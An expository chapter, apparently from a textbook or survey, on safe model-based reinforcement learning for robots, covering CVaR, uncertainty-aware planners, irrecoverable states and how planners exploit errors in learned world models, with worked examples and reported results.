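If the robot has a thermometer, the designer can include temperature in the state, so that the model treats freezing weather like a place the robot has never visited. With a Gaussian process trained only on warm days, some plausible models then predict a slide at −2°C, and a pessimistic planner keeps the robot off the bridge even though the training data contain no ice.

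## Planning for unlikely bad outcomes and for states with no way back

Suppose the delivery robot knows that the short route carries a risk of exactly 1 in 1,000 a day. Optimism and pessimism about the model now give the same answer, but the robot still has to decide how much weight to give an unlikely bad outcome. It also has to act early, because once it is sliding towards a river, it has no good action left.

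### The average over the worst outcomes

The usual way to give bad outcomes more weight is to use the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. At level τ, CVaR is the average result over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average at τ = 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as τ approaches 0.

The short route returns 2 on an ordinary day and 2 − 10,000 = −9,998 on a day with a catastrophe. The worst 5% of days consist of the 0.1% with a catastrophe and another 4.9% that are ordinary, so

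CVaR at 5% = (0.001 × (−9,998) + 0.049 × 2) / 0.05 = −198.

The mean is only −8. The long route always returns 1, so its CVaR is 1 at every level.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) also gives an equivalent definition of CVaR as the worst average that an opponent could produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/τ. At τ = 5%, the opponent can raise the risk on the short route from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, which lowers the average to 2 − 10,000/50 = −198. A robot that maximises its 5% CVaR therefore acts as if catastrophes were 20 times as frequent as they are.

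Using CVaR gives some protection against setting the penalty too low. With a penalty of 500, the short route has a mean of 1.5, which is better than the long route's, but its 5% CVaR is 2 − 500/50 = −8, which is worse. Below a penalty of 50, even the 5% CVaR favours the short route.

The length of the period over which outcomes are measured also matters. Among the worst 5% of days, only 1 in 50 has a catastrophe. But the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 30.6%, so all of the worst 5% of years include at least one.

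### Why simulated futures seldom contain the accident

A planner usually estimates CVaR from rollouts. It simulates each plan N times and averages the worst τN results, with τN rounded up to a whole number. With 20 rollouts and τ = 5%, the estimate is the result of the worst rollout.

The chance that 20 rollouts include a 1-in-1,000 event is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. For the other 98% of plans that use the short route, every rollout returns 2, so the estimated CVaR is also 2. Comparing plans makes the error worse. If the planner considers 100 slightly different ways to drive the short route, about two will have an accident in their rollouts. The planner discards those two and picks one of the rest, which are just as dangerous.

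To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident, the robot needs to simulate about 3,000 rollouts per plan, or 300,000 for 100 plans, every time it replans. One remedy is to simulate rare events on purpose, which a later section covers. Another is to calculate the risk from the noise that the model predicts, without waiting for an accident in a rollout.

*Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) describes a planner that avoids part of the sampling because it does not have to sample individual networks from its ensemble. Each network predicts a bell curve for the next state, and the planner replaces all of these curves with one that has the same overall mean and spread.

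However, a single bell curve can completely fail to represent a rare accident. Suppose a jammed wheel throws the robot 2 metres sideways once in 1,000 crossings, and the robot otherwise drives perfectly straight. The standard deviation of its sideways position is then √(0.001 × 2²), or about 6 centimetres. Under a bell curve with that spread, a 2-metre throw is about 32 standard deviations from the mean and has practically no chance of happening. Twenty rollouts of a model that includes the jam would still have a 2% chance of showing it. A planner that calculates risk therefore needs a model with a separate outcome for the jam or with heavier tails, as described earlier.

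### Seeking what is unknown and avoiding what is random

Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, built a planner called RAZER that treats epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in opposite ways. It uses model predictive control. At each step, it samples many action sequences, scores each one with an ensemble of networks, keeps the best few and samples new sequences close to them, for several rounds. The planner minimises

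task cost + w_A × A − w_E × E + w_S × V,

where the w's are weights that the designer sets. A is the aleatoric standard deviation added up over the steps of the plan, E is the same total for epistemic uncertainty, and V is the number of steps at which the probability of being in a forbidden region exceeds a limit δ. The plan becomes less attractive if its results are random and more attractive if the model knows little about them.

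RAZER simulates each action sequence in two ways to separate the two uncertainties. It computes A by averaging the noise variance that the networks predict along rollouts with random noise. For E, it runs rollouts without random noise and measures how much the networks disagree.

The safety term combines both uncertainties, since a robot should stay out of a fire whichever uncertainty the risk comes from. RAZER fits a bell curve to the simulated positions at each step and calculates how much of it lies in the forbidden region. The limit δ applies to each step separately, so with δ = 0.01 the risk of a 30-step plan could be as high as 30%.

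A single term combining both kinds of uncertainty would not work. Suppose a windy bridge has an aleatoric uncertainty of 1 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0, and a new bridge has the reverse, so their totals are equal. If the planner treats the total as a bonus, the robot keeps returning to the windy bridge, as it did to the drawbridge earlier. If the planner treats it as a penalty, the robot also avoids the new bridge and never finds out that it is harmless. RAZER uses separate terms, so it penalises the windy bridge and rewards a visit to the new one.

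Vlastelica and colleagues tested this idea in a maze with three bridges over lava. The longest route has walls, a shorter one has none, and random gusts sweep across the shortest. They compared RAZER with PETS, an earlier planner that uses the same kind of ensemble but minimises only the average predicted cost. PETS found the bridge without walls and stopped exploring, while RAZER explored more of the maze as its bonus grew.

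In the next test, both planners used the same model, trained on data that RAZER had collected with the bonus. PETS succeeded in only 58% of runs because it sometimes tried the windy bridge, while RAZER succeeded in 96% with a suitable noise penalty, so the difference must come from the planning. But none of the experiments tested a planner that merges the two uncertainties into one term, so the case for separating them rests partly on the argument about the two bridges. The training data also covered every part of the maze, so the 96% measures planning after exploration, not safety during it.

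The other three environments were simulated robots:

- A running "half-cheetah" had random noise in its movements at high speed. With the noise penalty it reached higher returns sooner, and with the safety term it seldom broke a height limit, unlike PETS.
- A robot arm had an unreliable grip over part of a table. It learned to slide the box through that part and lift it afterwards, and it dropped the box in fewer than 20% of runs even with considerable noise.
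- A four-legged robot had to lean over a fragile object. It almost always avoided the object but followed its targets slightly less accurately.

For the arm and the four-legged robot, the planner used noisy copies of the simulator instead of a learned model, so these two experiments did not test the effect of errors in learning.

The noise penalty also handles rare catastrophes poorly, because it measures randomness, not harm. The wheel jam adds about 6 centimetres to the standard deviation, and a harmless wobble on cobblestones might add as much. Vlastelica and colleagues assume that noisy places are hard to control, and they call this perhaps the most questionable use of uncertainty in their method. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) goes further and argues that model uncertainty fails as a signal of risk. In its test, a simulated robot drove among eight fixed and four moving obstacles,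 using the same planner with four different models. An ensemble of three networks predicted better than a single learned network, but the robot planned worse with the ensemble and had a collision rate of 38%.

### When the probability of the accident is uncertain too

CVaR doesn't protect against a danger that the model leaves out. If the robot estimates its risk as 0 after 200 trips without an accident, multiplying that estimate by 20 still gives 0, so the 5% CVaR of the short route is 2.

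Löhr and colleagues therefore plan for the worst risk that the data leave plausible. They count a probability p as plausible if it explains the data at least α times as well as the best estimate does. For k trips without an accident, this means

(1 − p)^k ≥ α.

With α = 0.05, the rule of three again gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the risk after 200 clean trips. CVaR multiplies this by 20 to give 30%, so the cautious value of the short route is 2 − 0.3 × 10,000, or about −3,000.

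They tested the rule on a small driving task. A short route crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives, but it has a better average reward than the safe detour. Each agent plans from a fixed dataset with k observations of each hazardous cell. An agent that maximised its average estimated reward always took the short route. An agent that used CVaR with the estimated probabilities also took it until the data contained a crash. The agent that used CVaR with the worst plausible probabilities never crashed, whatever the value of k.

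This comparison isolates the effect well because the two CVaR agents differ only in how they treat epistemic uncertainty. It also shows that RAZER's optimism would be a mistake for an agent that plans from a fixed dataset, since that agent cannot learn from visiting an unfamiliar place and so takes the risk for no gain. The task is tiny, though, and a designer using a neural network cannot count crashes in each cell.

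Combining the two kinds of caution greatly increases the experience an agent needs. The delivery robot needed about 30,000 clean trips before it could prefer the short route on average. To prefer that route at the 5% CVaR, the robot must establish that the risk is below 1 in 200,000. That takes about 600,000 clean trips, or more than 1,600 years at one trip a day.

### States with no way back

A planner that only checks whether the next step is a catastrophe may detect the danger too late. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2021), Thomas, Luo and Ma call a state *irrecoverable* if it is not itself a safety violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. For example, a car may still be 5 metres from a pedestrian but moving too fast to stop in time.

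The designer has to specify which states are violations, such as hitting the pedestrian, but doesn't have to identify the irrecoverable states, which would require knowing exactly how the car brakes. However, Thomas and colleagues assume that from any irrecoverable state, a violation must occur within H steps, whatever the agent does.

They then change the task so that an agent that commits a violation stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. The question is how large C must be. An action that leads to an irrecoverable state or a violation can at best earn the highest reward, r_max, for H steps before the penalties begin. With a discount factor γ, its value is at most

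[r_max × (1 − γ^H) − C × γ^H] / (1 − γ).

An action that keeps the agent safe can at worst earn the lowest reward, r_min, forever, which is worth r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is always better if the first value is below the second, which means

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

Suppose the robot's rewards lie between 0 and 2 and γ = 0.99. A penalty of C at every step from arrival onward reduces the discounted return by the same amount as a single penalty of 100C on arrival.

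| Longest time from the point of no return to the violation | C must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.21 | 21 |
| 100 steps | 3.5 | 346 |
| 500 steps | 302 | about 30,200 |

The penalty grows with H because discounting reduces the weight of later disasters. It is small for H = 10 only because the environment is deterministic, so an agent that passes the point of no return is certain to incur it. If taking the risk leads to an accident only once in 1,000 times, the penalty has to be about 1,000 times the reward the agent would gain from the risk.

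Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random environments but do not test it. In this extension, an action is irrecoverable if it leads to a violation with probability at least p even when the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. They write q for the lowest probability that the violation occurs within H steps. Their derivation gives a usable penalty only if qγ^H is greater than p. But q cannot exceed p, as they note, and γ^H is less than 1. With non-negative rewards, no penalty meets the condition, so the method does not cover violations that depend on chance.

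A similar result holds for a learned model if the agent plans pessimistically. The model predicts a set of possible next states, and the agent values each action by the worst state in the set. As long as the set always contains the true next state, the action with the highest value is safe if that value is at least r_min / (1 − γ). Far from the data, the set is so large that probably no action reaches this threshold.

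The practical algorithm, SMBPO, trains a policy on short rollouts from states the agent has actually visited, and updates C as it observes new rewards. It departs from the theorem by averaging the ensemble's predictions instead of taking the worst one, because taking the worst made the agent too cautious to explore.

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots. Three had to run without falling over, and the fourth had to run without touching the ground with its head. They used γ = 0.99 and rollouts of 10 steps. Over five runs per task, SMBPO earned at least as much reward as four model-free safety methods, with a fraction of their violations. The same algorithm without the penalty (C = 0) learned about as quickly but had more violations. This is good evidence that the penalty reduces frequent accidents. The penalty does not prevent the first accident, since SMBPO begins with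 random actions and the robots are free to fall while it learns.

### When the model does not look far enough ahead

Suppose the robot starts to slide at the top of an icy slope and reaches the river 30 steps later. A 10-step rollout from the top ends partway down, where the robot is still upright and earning 2 points a step. Even if the model predicts all 10 steps correctly, the rollout ends before the penalty.

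SMBPO adds an estimate of future value at the end of each rollout, which could in principle account for the river even when the rollout stops before reaching it. But the estimate has to be learned from rollouts that do reach the river. Those rollouts must start within 10 steps of it, from states that the robot has really visited. The robot would therefore already have to be sliding before it could learn from its model that the slide ends in the river.

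Even a perfect model with unlimited foresight can fail if the designer underestimates H when setting the penalty. Suppose the designer assumes that H is 10 and sets C to 0.22, but the disaster takes 100 steps. A robot that passes the point of no return can earn 2 a step for 100 steps before the penalties begin. With discounting, the total is about 119, including the penalties. Staying safe and earning 1 a step forever is worth 100, so the optimal policy leads to the disaster.

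Longer rollouts help with the first problem but give errors more time to grow. In the earlier example, an error of 1 millimetre per step grew to 1.6 centimetres after 10 steps and to more than a metre after 50. Short rollouts therefore suit a car that can stop within a second or two much better than a ship that needs many minutes. For slow disasters, the designer can treat an earlier warning sign, such as a speed above 1 metre per second on the slope, as the violation, though this requires knowing about the slope.

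### Whether caution stops the agent from learning

A common objection to risk-averse agents is that they learn too little or stop doing their task, and most of the work above contains evidence for this. With a large noise penalty, RAZER became so conservative that it moved only slowly. With a larger C, SMBPO had fewer violations but learned more slowly. *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* (Radic Webster and Flach, 2021) penalised epistemic uncertainty, which RAZER rewards. Its agent stayed in familiar areas and earned less reward.

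Caution can fail to make an agent safe. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard model-free algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks and found that the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget of 25. They then tried four kinds of stronger constraint, including two that used CVaR. As the constraints became stricter, the return fell towards zero, but the cost of the worst episodes stayed above about 130.

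On running and walking tasks with a speed limit, the same kind of caution reduced performance much less. A simulated one-legged hopper trained with a CVaR penalty had an average return of 2,877 and a worst-10% cost of 1.0, compared with 1,164 and 97 for a standard Lagrangian method. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference between tasks lies in how often an agent can be both safe and productive. On two of the running and walking tasks, at least 99.5% of the cautious agent's episodes were within budget, with high returns. On a button-pressing navigation task, only 7% of its episodes were both safe and productive.

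This explanation is plausible, but every success was in one family of tasks and every failure was in the other, so some other difference between the tasks could be the cause. The algorithms were also model-free, and a planner that can foresee a collision might do better in navigation. The results are also weak evidence about catastrophes, because an evaluation of 100 episodes would usually miss a 1-in-1,000 event.

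Optimistic exploration is one way to keep a risk-averse agent learning. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the CVaR of the final policy's cost. According to Tetteh and Fleming, it collects data with a separate policy that favours high estimates of reward and low estimates of cost. Because this separate policy runs during training, the approach is reasonable when a violation means spending a few seconds in a marked area, but dangerous when even one violation is unacceptable.

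A safer way to avoid unnecessary caution is to apply CVaR to the cost alone. Suppose a route through a market returns 4 on half of all days and 0 on the others, because customers sometimes tip. Its mean return is 2 but its 5% CVaR is 0, so a robot that maximises the CVaR of its return would take the long route and lose a point a day on average to avoid harmless variation in tips. If only damage counts as a cost, both routes have a cost of zero and the robot can go through the market.

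Better sensors can also reduce the reward a robot loses by being cautious. The icy bridge causes a catastrophe on 1 trip in 1,000 overall, so with the short route's rewards its 5% CVaR is −198, and a risk-averse robot without a thermometer never uses it. With a thermometer and a model that has learned the effects of ice, the robot can assess the bridge each day. On the 499 days in 500 without ice, the bridge's CVaR is 2 and the robot crosses. On an icy day, the robot would slide into the river on half of its crossings, so the CVaR is −9,998 and it stays off the bridge.

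## How planners exploit errors in a learned model, and how to limit it

A risk-averse planner still depends on its learned model to tell safe plans from dangerous ones. Even small errors in the model can matter, because they make some plans look safer than they are and others more dangerous. The planner searches for the plan that looks best, so it tends to favor plans that the model wrongly rates as safe. *Model exploitation* is this tendency to choose plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

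### Why more search makes the error larger

Suppose the delivery robot compares 1,000 plans, each with a true catastrophe probability of 2%. Its model estimates each probability with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The estimates average 2%, as they should. But the lowest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the plan that looks safest has an estimated risk of

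2% − 3.24 × 0.5% ≈ 0.4%.

The chosen plan's true risk is still 2%, five times its estimated risk. With 10 plans, the lowest estimate would be about 1.2%, and with 10,000 it would be about 0.1%. A more thorough search lowers the chosen plan's estimated risk but not its true risk. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this effect, known as the *optimizer's curse*, to overfitting in machine learning.

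Plans usually differ in their true risk too, so searching does some good. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the best-looking of several candidates overstates its quality. For 1,000 candidates it is

(1 − h) × s × 3.24,

where s is the standard deviation of the estimates and h is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. If the true risks of the robot's plans had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, s would be 0.54 and h would be 0.14. The safest-looking plan would then appear to carry a risk of 0.26% and really carry 1.76%. The search would reduce the real risk by 0.24 points and hide another 1.5.

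Choosing the model optimistically adds to the effect. Suppose the robot has five plausible models with independent errors and judges each plan by the most favourable one. It then picks the lowest of 5,000 estimates, which is about 0.16%. If it instead judges each plan by the least favourable model, the plan it picks has an estimate of about 1.6%, much closer to the truth. This protection disappears if all five models make the same mistake.

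An exploration bonus can make a planner exploit model errors more by drawing it towards unfamiliar plans, for which the errors are larger. Even without a bonus, if the standard deviation of the error is 0.1 points for familiar plans and 0.5 for unfamiliar ones, the plan that looks safest will almost certainly be an unfamiliar one.

The bias is worst for rare harms. Suppose the model estimates each plan's risks by counting events in 800 recorded trips of that plan. If every plan scrapes a kerb on 30% of trips, the lowest of the 1,000 estimates is about 25%, which is still close to the true risk. If every plan has a catastrophe on 1 trip in 1,000, about 450 of the plans have no catastrophe in their records, so their estimated risk is zero. The planner can then choose whichever of these plans earns the most reward, and a dangerous shortcut often earns more than a safe detour.

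### Measuring exploitation directly

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in world models released by other researchers. The usual planner, the *cross-entropy method*, searches much as RAZER does. In each of 30 rounds, it samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 lowest-cost ones. Cost here means the predicted distance from a goal, not a safety cost. After every round, Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator.

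In one task, an agent had to go through a door between two rooms. The plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling. At round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. By round 20, only 44% did, so the planner was choosing plans mostly based on the model's errors.

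The team tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them. Exploitation is therefore common but not universal, so a designer has to test for it.

On the door task, the model's predicted cost barely distinguished failing plans from successful ones, with a score of 0.51, where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised the success rate on that task from 39% to 52%, but lowered it on two others.

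Replanning can hide the fact that a planner exploits model errors. The standard test for the door task stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again. Under those rules, the ordinary planner succeeded on 88% of problems with its first two plans. A high success rate with replanning is weak evidence that a planner is safe, because a robot that drives off a loading dock can't try again the way an agent that walks into a wall can.

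### Errors that build up over a rollout

Small prediction errors can grow over a rollout, a problem called *compounding error*. It gets worse if an error puts the simulated robot in a state the real robot would never reach, because the model probably has no data there. *WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a video world model, warns that errors accumulate early in long rollouts and can produce scenes that look plausible but are physically wrong, including false signs of success. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce more of these false signs.

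*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan. It calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. For environments with finitely many states and actions, it proves that some pair of fixed policies is reversed in this way unless all fixed policies rank in the same order in both the model and the environment, or all score equally in one of them.

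Many of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also asks when an agent can rule out large ones. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no two policies differ by more than ε in the model and by more than ε the other way in reality, as long as

1/(1 − γ) ≤ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

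The left side is the effective planning horizon in steps. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 11 steps.

A severe catastrophe shortens this limit. The delivery robot's rewards range from −10,000 to 2. To rule out reversals of more than 1 point, we must rescale the rewards and set ε to about 1/10,000. The limit for a model with δ = 0.01 is then 1.01 steps, so the agent can hardly plan. To plan 11 steps ahead, it would need a δ below about one in a million. The bound is tight, meaning that some environment reaches it, but a typical environment may allow much longer plans for the same δ.

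### Old data and new behaviour

A model also becomes less reliable when the agent's behaviour changes, because it was trained on data from earlier policies and the new policy may visit different states. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a model's average error on past data can be made arbitrarily small, yet the option it recommends has no real benefit. Testing the model on held-out past data does not expose the problem, because the error is concentrated near an option that rarely appears in those data.

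*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports an example from a simulated robot arm. The team trained a planner inside a fixed world model. In some failed episodes, the gripper missed a cube, but the model predicted that the cube had attached to the arm. Better search could not fix this error, so the team ran the planner, added its failures to the model's data and retrained both. On the harder problems, this raised the success rate from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another.

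This is the most direct way to fix a wrong model, and it works well when a failure only means missing a cube. When a failure is a catastrophe, however, the missing data are accidents, so the agent would have to collect them in a simulator that already represents the danger correctly.

### Accurate on average but wrong at the edge

Training usually minimises a model's average prediction error, while safety may depend on a few states. This is a case of *objective mismatch*. Suppose model A predicts the robot's position with an error of 1 centimetre everywhere. Model B has an error of 0.5 centimetres on 99 steps out of 100 and 20 centimetres on the step beside the loading dock. Model B has the lower average error, at 0.7 centimetres. But if the robot plans to stop 15 centimetres from the dock's edge, only model A is accurate enough to ensure that it doesn't go over.

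Tian and colleagues traced much of the exploitation on the door task to this kind of mistake. For each unit of action in the training data, the images showed the agent moving two units, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates, and its validation error looked normal. Retraining on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%. On another task, recalculating some of a model's internal statistics cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, yet the search later lost 10% of the problems it had solved, up slightly from 7%.

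Better prediction of failures does not guarantee better control. The repaired models in *World Models Dream of Success* recognised more failures, but on one benchmark the repair traded off against control. Using a repaired model to choose the best of several candidates had no statistically established benefit.

World models that predict images also handle small objects poorly. A glass bottle in the road that covers 10 × 10 pixels makes up 0.15% of a 256 × 256 image, so a model trained to minimize average pixel error is penalized very little for leaving it out. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) point out in *RENEW* that even large video models let objects vanish between frames or pass through solid surfaces. They also mention a real robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped under it and kept driving. *PlayWorld* (2026) notes that small errors in an object's position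 or in the timing of a contact can completely change the outcome of a robot's task.

This evidence is indirect because it doesn't include measurements of how often a model leaves small hazards out of its predictions. A designer can measure this by starting rollouts from scenes that contain a known hazard and counting how many still contain it after 10 or 50 steps. Training the model to predict costs as well as images penalizes it for leaving out the bottle, but only if the data include the cost of hitting one.

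### Shorter rollouts and narrower searches

MBPO (model-based policy optimization), a 2019 method, limits compounding error by using short model rollouts that start from states the agent has visited in the real environment. SMBPO, from the previous section, adds a safety penalty to this scheme. Because the rollouts are short, both methods can miss disasters that develop slowly.

*WoVR*, a newer approach to the same problem, starts some rollouts near decisive moments, such as just before a robot touches an object, so the model does not have to predict all the steps leading up to them. The delivery robot could start rollouts at the entrance to the alley, but only if somebody had already recorded the alley.

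A planner can also search less widely. *Back on Track* (2026) samples action sequences close to those of an existing policy, because implausible actions push the world model outside its training data, where the planner can exploit its errors. *CriticJEPA* (2026) uses a world model to rank plans proposed by another system. These rankings were informative even when the model's rankings of plans from its own search were not. Both approaches give the planner fewer chances to exploit model errors, but they depend on the proposals including a good plan.

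### Penalties for suspicious plans

*MOPO*, from 2020, learns from a fixed dataset and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × model uncertainty.

Suppose an unfamiliar street has a predicted reward of 2 and an uncertainty of 0.3. With λ = 5, its adjusted reward is 2 − 5 × 0.3 = 0.5, so the robot prefers a familiar street worth 1. The robot might avoid a dangerous street this way, or it might miss a harmless shortcut. Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that such caution limits an agent's ability to generalise, which is one of the main reasons for using a model.

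A penalty for uncertainty also misses errors in predictions that the model is confident about. On the door task, Tian and colleagues found that penalising disagreement among five models raised success from 39% to 61%, while their own *round-trip check* reached 76%. The check uses a small network to infer the total of the actions needed to move the agent between two successive predicted states, and penalises the plan if this differs from the planned total. For example, it would penalise a plan to drive forward by 1 metre if the predicted images show the robot moving 3 metres.

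The check added only 0.2% to 3.1% to the planning time and did not require retraining the world model. It gave no significant gain where exploitation was already low, and on one such task success fell from 67% to 52%. It also would not protect the robot from ice, because a model trained only on dry roads predicts ordinary braking in response to ordinary brake commands, and the check would detect no inconsistency.

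*HaWMPO* (2026) uses a similar penalty in training robot policies, reducing the influence of rollouts that seem to contain hallucinations. After training in a fixed world model, its policy succeeded on 63.7% of simulated tasks on average, 15 percentage points more than the policy it started from and 2.8 more than the strongest alternative. The best penalty weight was 0.3 for two groups of tasks and 1 for the third, so a designer still has to tune it.

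*StressDream* (2026) steers a video model towards pessimistic futures and trains the policy on them. The resulting policies succeeded more often than policies trained on ordinary predictions. But the method cannot generate an outcome that is missing from the model's distribution, even if that outcome is plausible in reality.

### Repairing the model with human judgement

Penalties leave the model's errors in place. RENEW tries to correct them by having people choose which of two imagined rollouts is more realistic. People have to judge realism rather than success, because someone asked which agent did better might prefer one that reached its goal by passing through a wall.

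RENEW selects starting states where an ensemble disagrees most, then trains the model to give the preferred rollout a higher probability. In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, versus 93.2% with randomly chosen comparisons. The environments were small, and a program that knew the true dynamics supplied the preferences in place of people.

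Each comparison also provides little information. A model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match the accuracy of one trained on 1,000 recorded moves. The method is therefore better suited to correcting an existing model than to training a new one. Like ReQueST, it cannot be used to learn how often a wheel jams.

### Caution that adapts to violations

The right amount of caution changes as the model improves. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called CAP that adjusts it during training. CAP raises the predicted cost of each step from c to c + κu, where u measures the model's uncertainty, and requires the expected total to stay within the budget d. After each episode it updates the weight:

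new κ = old κ + α × (observed cost − d).

If the agent exceeds its budget, κ rises and the agent becomes more cautious. If it stays under budget, κ falls, though never below zero.

For environments with finitely many states, Ma and colleagues also prove that a large enough fixed penalty keeps every policy during training within budget, with high probability. The uncertainty in their proof is

u = √(S × ln(4KSA/δ) / (8n))

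for S states, A actions, K episodes and n visits to the state and action in question. With 100 states, four actions, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, reducing u to 0.01 takes about 2.2 million visits to each pair. The penalty can be so large that no policy meets the budget, so Ma and colleagues use κ/√n in practice and adapt κ.

Adapting κ works for frequent, minor costs but has a serious flaw for catastrophes. Suppose d is 0.001, α is 1 and a catastrophe costs 1. Each episode without a catastrophe lowers κ by 0.001 and each catastrophe raises it by 0.999, so the agent grows less cautious for as long as nothing goes wrong. Either κ falls to zero or it settles at a level where the agent has about one catastrophe in 1,000 episodes, the rate that the budget d allows. With a budget of zero, κ never falls, but it rises only after a catastrophe.

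More recent methods, such as SOOPER, set their penalty weights from assumptions about the environment instead of waiting for violations.

### Evidence from outside the model

Model errors are less likely to mislead a planner if some of its evidence about danger comes from measurements. An agent can train a *cost critic*, a network that estimates future cost, on costs it has actually incurred. This avoids long model rollouts, but the critic can still be wrong about states for which it has no data, and it can learn about a catastrophe only from examples.

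Distance measurements can provide evidence about danger without an accident. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) uses distance measurements in the agent's observations to train a network that predicts the distance to the nearest violation. At each step, the planner looks for a plan that keeps a chosen margin from every predicted violation and does not approach one too quickly. Younger tested this on two Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks in which the first violation ended the episode.

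The margin matters because a planner that maximises reward tends to go right up to the predicted boundary, where any error in the wrong direction causes a violation. On the easier task, violations fell from 57% of episodes with no margin to 7% with a margin of 0.5 metres. The average return peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 metres and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 metres. On the harder task, which had more obstacles, a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres reduced violations from 37% to 13%, but a margin of 0.5 metres raised them to 43%, probably because the planner often found no plan that satisfied the margin.

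In the main comparison, 21% of episodes still ended in a violation, compared with 25% for each of two sampling planners. The difference could be due to chance. The learned distances were still useful for predicting violations. With a margin of at least 0.1 metres, a violation soon followed about 4 in 10,000 plans that passed the safety check and 3 in 100 that failed it. Between 93% and 98% of violations followed a plan that had failed the check. The agent carried on after a failed check because it had no fallback, which Younger suggests adding.

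That check takes place inside the model. Before each action, the delivery robot could also compare its measured distance from the dock with a stopping distance established in real brake tests. It could stop if its last movement fell outside the prediction's error bars. Such checks require reliable sensors, a safe way to stop and enough time. Younger's planner took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per step when it looked 10 steps ahead, and a robot moving at 1.8 metres per second travels 0.7 to 1.3 metres in that time.

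### Safe agents built on world models

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022) introduced LAMBDA, which samples several plausible world models and simulates behaviour in them from recorded states. It estimates reward optimistically and safety cost pessimistically, then updates its policy and a Lagrangian penalty before collecting another episode.

*SafeDreamer* (2023) trains a policy in a similar loop, with separate critics for reward and cost. It can act with that policy or with an online planner that searches for high reward within a cost limit. It first collects data with a random policy, so it offers no protection from a catastrophe at the start of training.

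Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, compared SafeDreamer with their own agent, SPOWL. SPOWL's model predicts rewards, costs and future values without reconstructing the observations. (Adding a decoder to reconstruct them lowered the reward and did not improve safety.) SPOWL chooses each action in three steps:

1. It uses the model to simulate action sequences from its safe policy, then averages their predicted reward and cost.
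2. It searches for three-step plans with at least that much reward and at most that much cost.
3. It takes the first action of the best plan only if the value estimates rate that action at least as good as the policy's own action on both reward and cost. Otherwise, it follows the policy.

The limit on cost therefore adapts as the policy improves. With a fixed limit, the agent either explored too little or had many violations. More than 60% of SPOWL's actions came from the planner. But the comparison in the last step relies on learned estimates, so it would miss a danger that is absent from all of them. Latyshev and colleagues also found that using the lowest cost estimate in an ensemble led to dangerous violations, while using the highest made the agent too cautious, so they used the average.

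The table gives the return and the cost per episode after 5 million training steps. TD-MPC2 is a similar world-model agent without a safety constraint.

| Task | SPOWL: return / cost | SafeDreamer: return / cost | TD-MPC2: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal, level 1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| Point robot, goal, level 2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
| Point robot, buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 33.4 / 103.3 |
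| Car, goal | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
| Four-legged robot, goal | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 27.9 / 72.6 |

SPOWL kept much more of the unconstrained agent's return than SafeDreamer did, with a small safety cost. SafeDreamer was often safer, partly because it earned little return. The comparison may understate SafeDreamer's abilities, since it was tested here on numerical sensor readings and earlier tests had used images.

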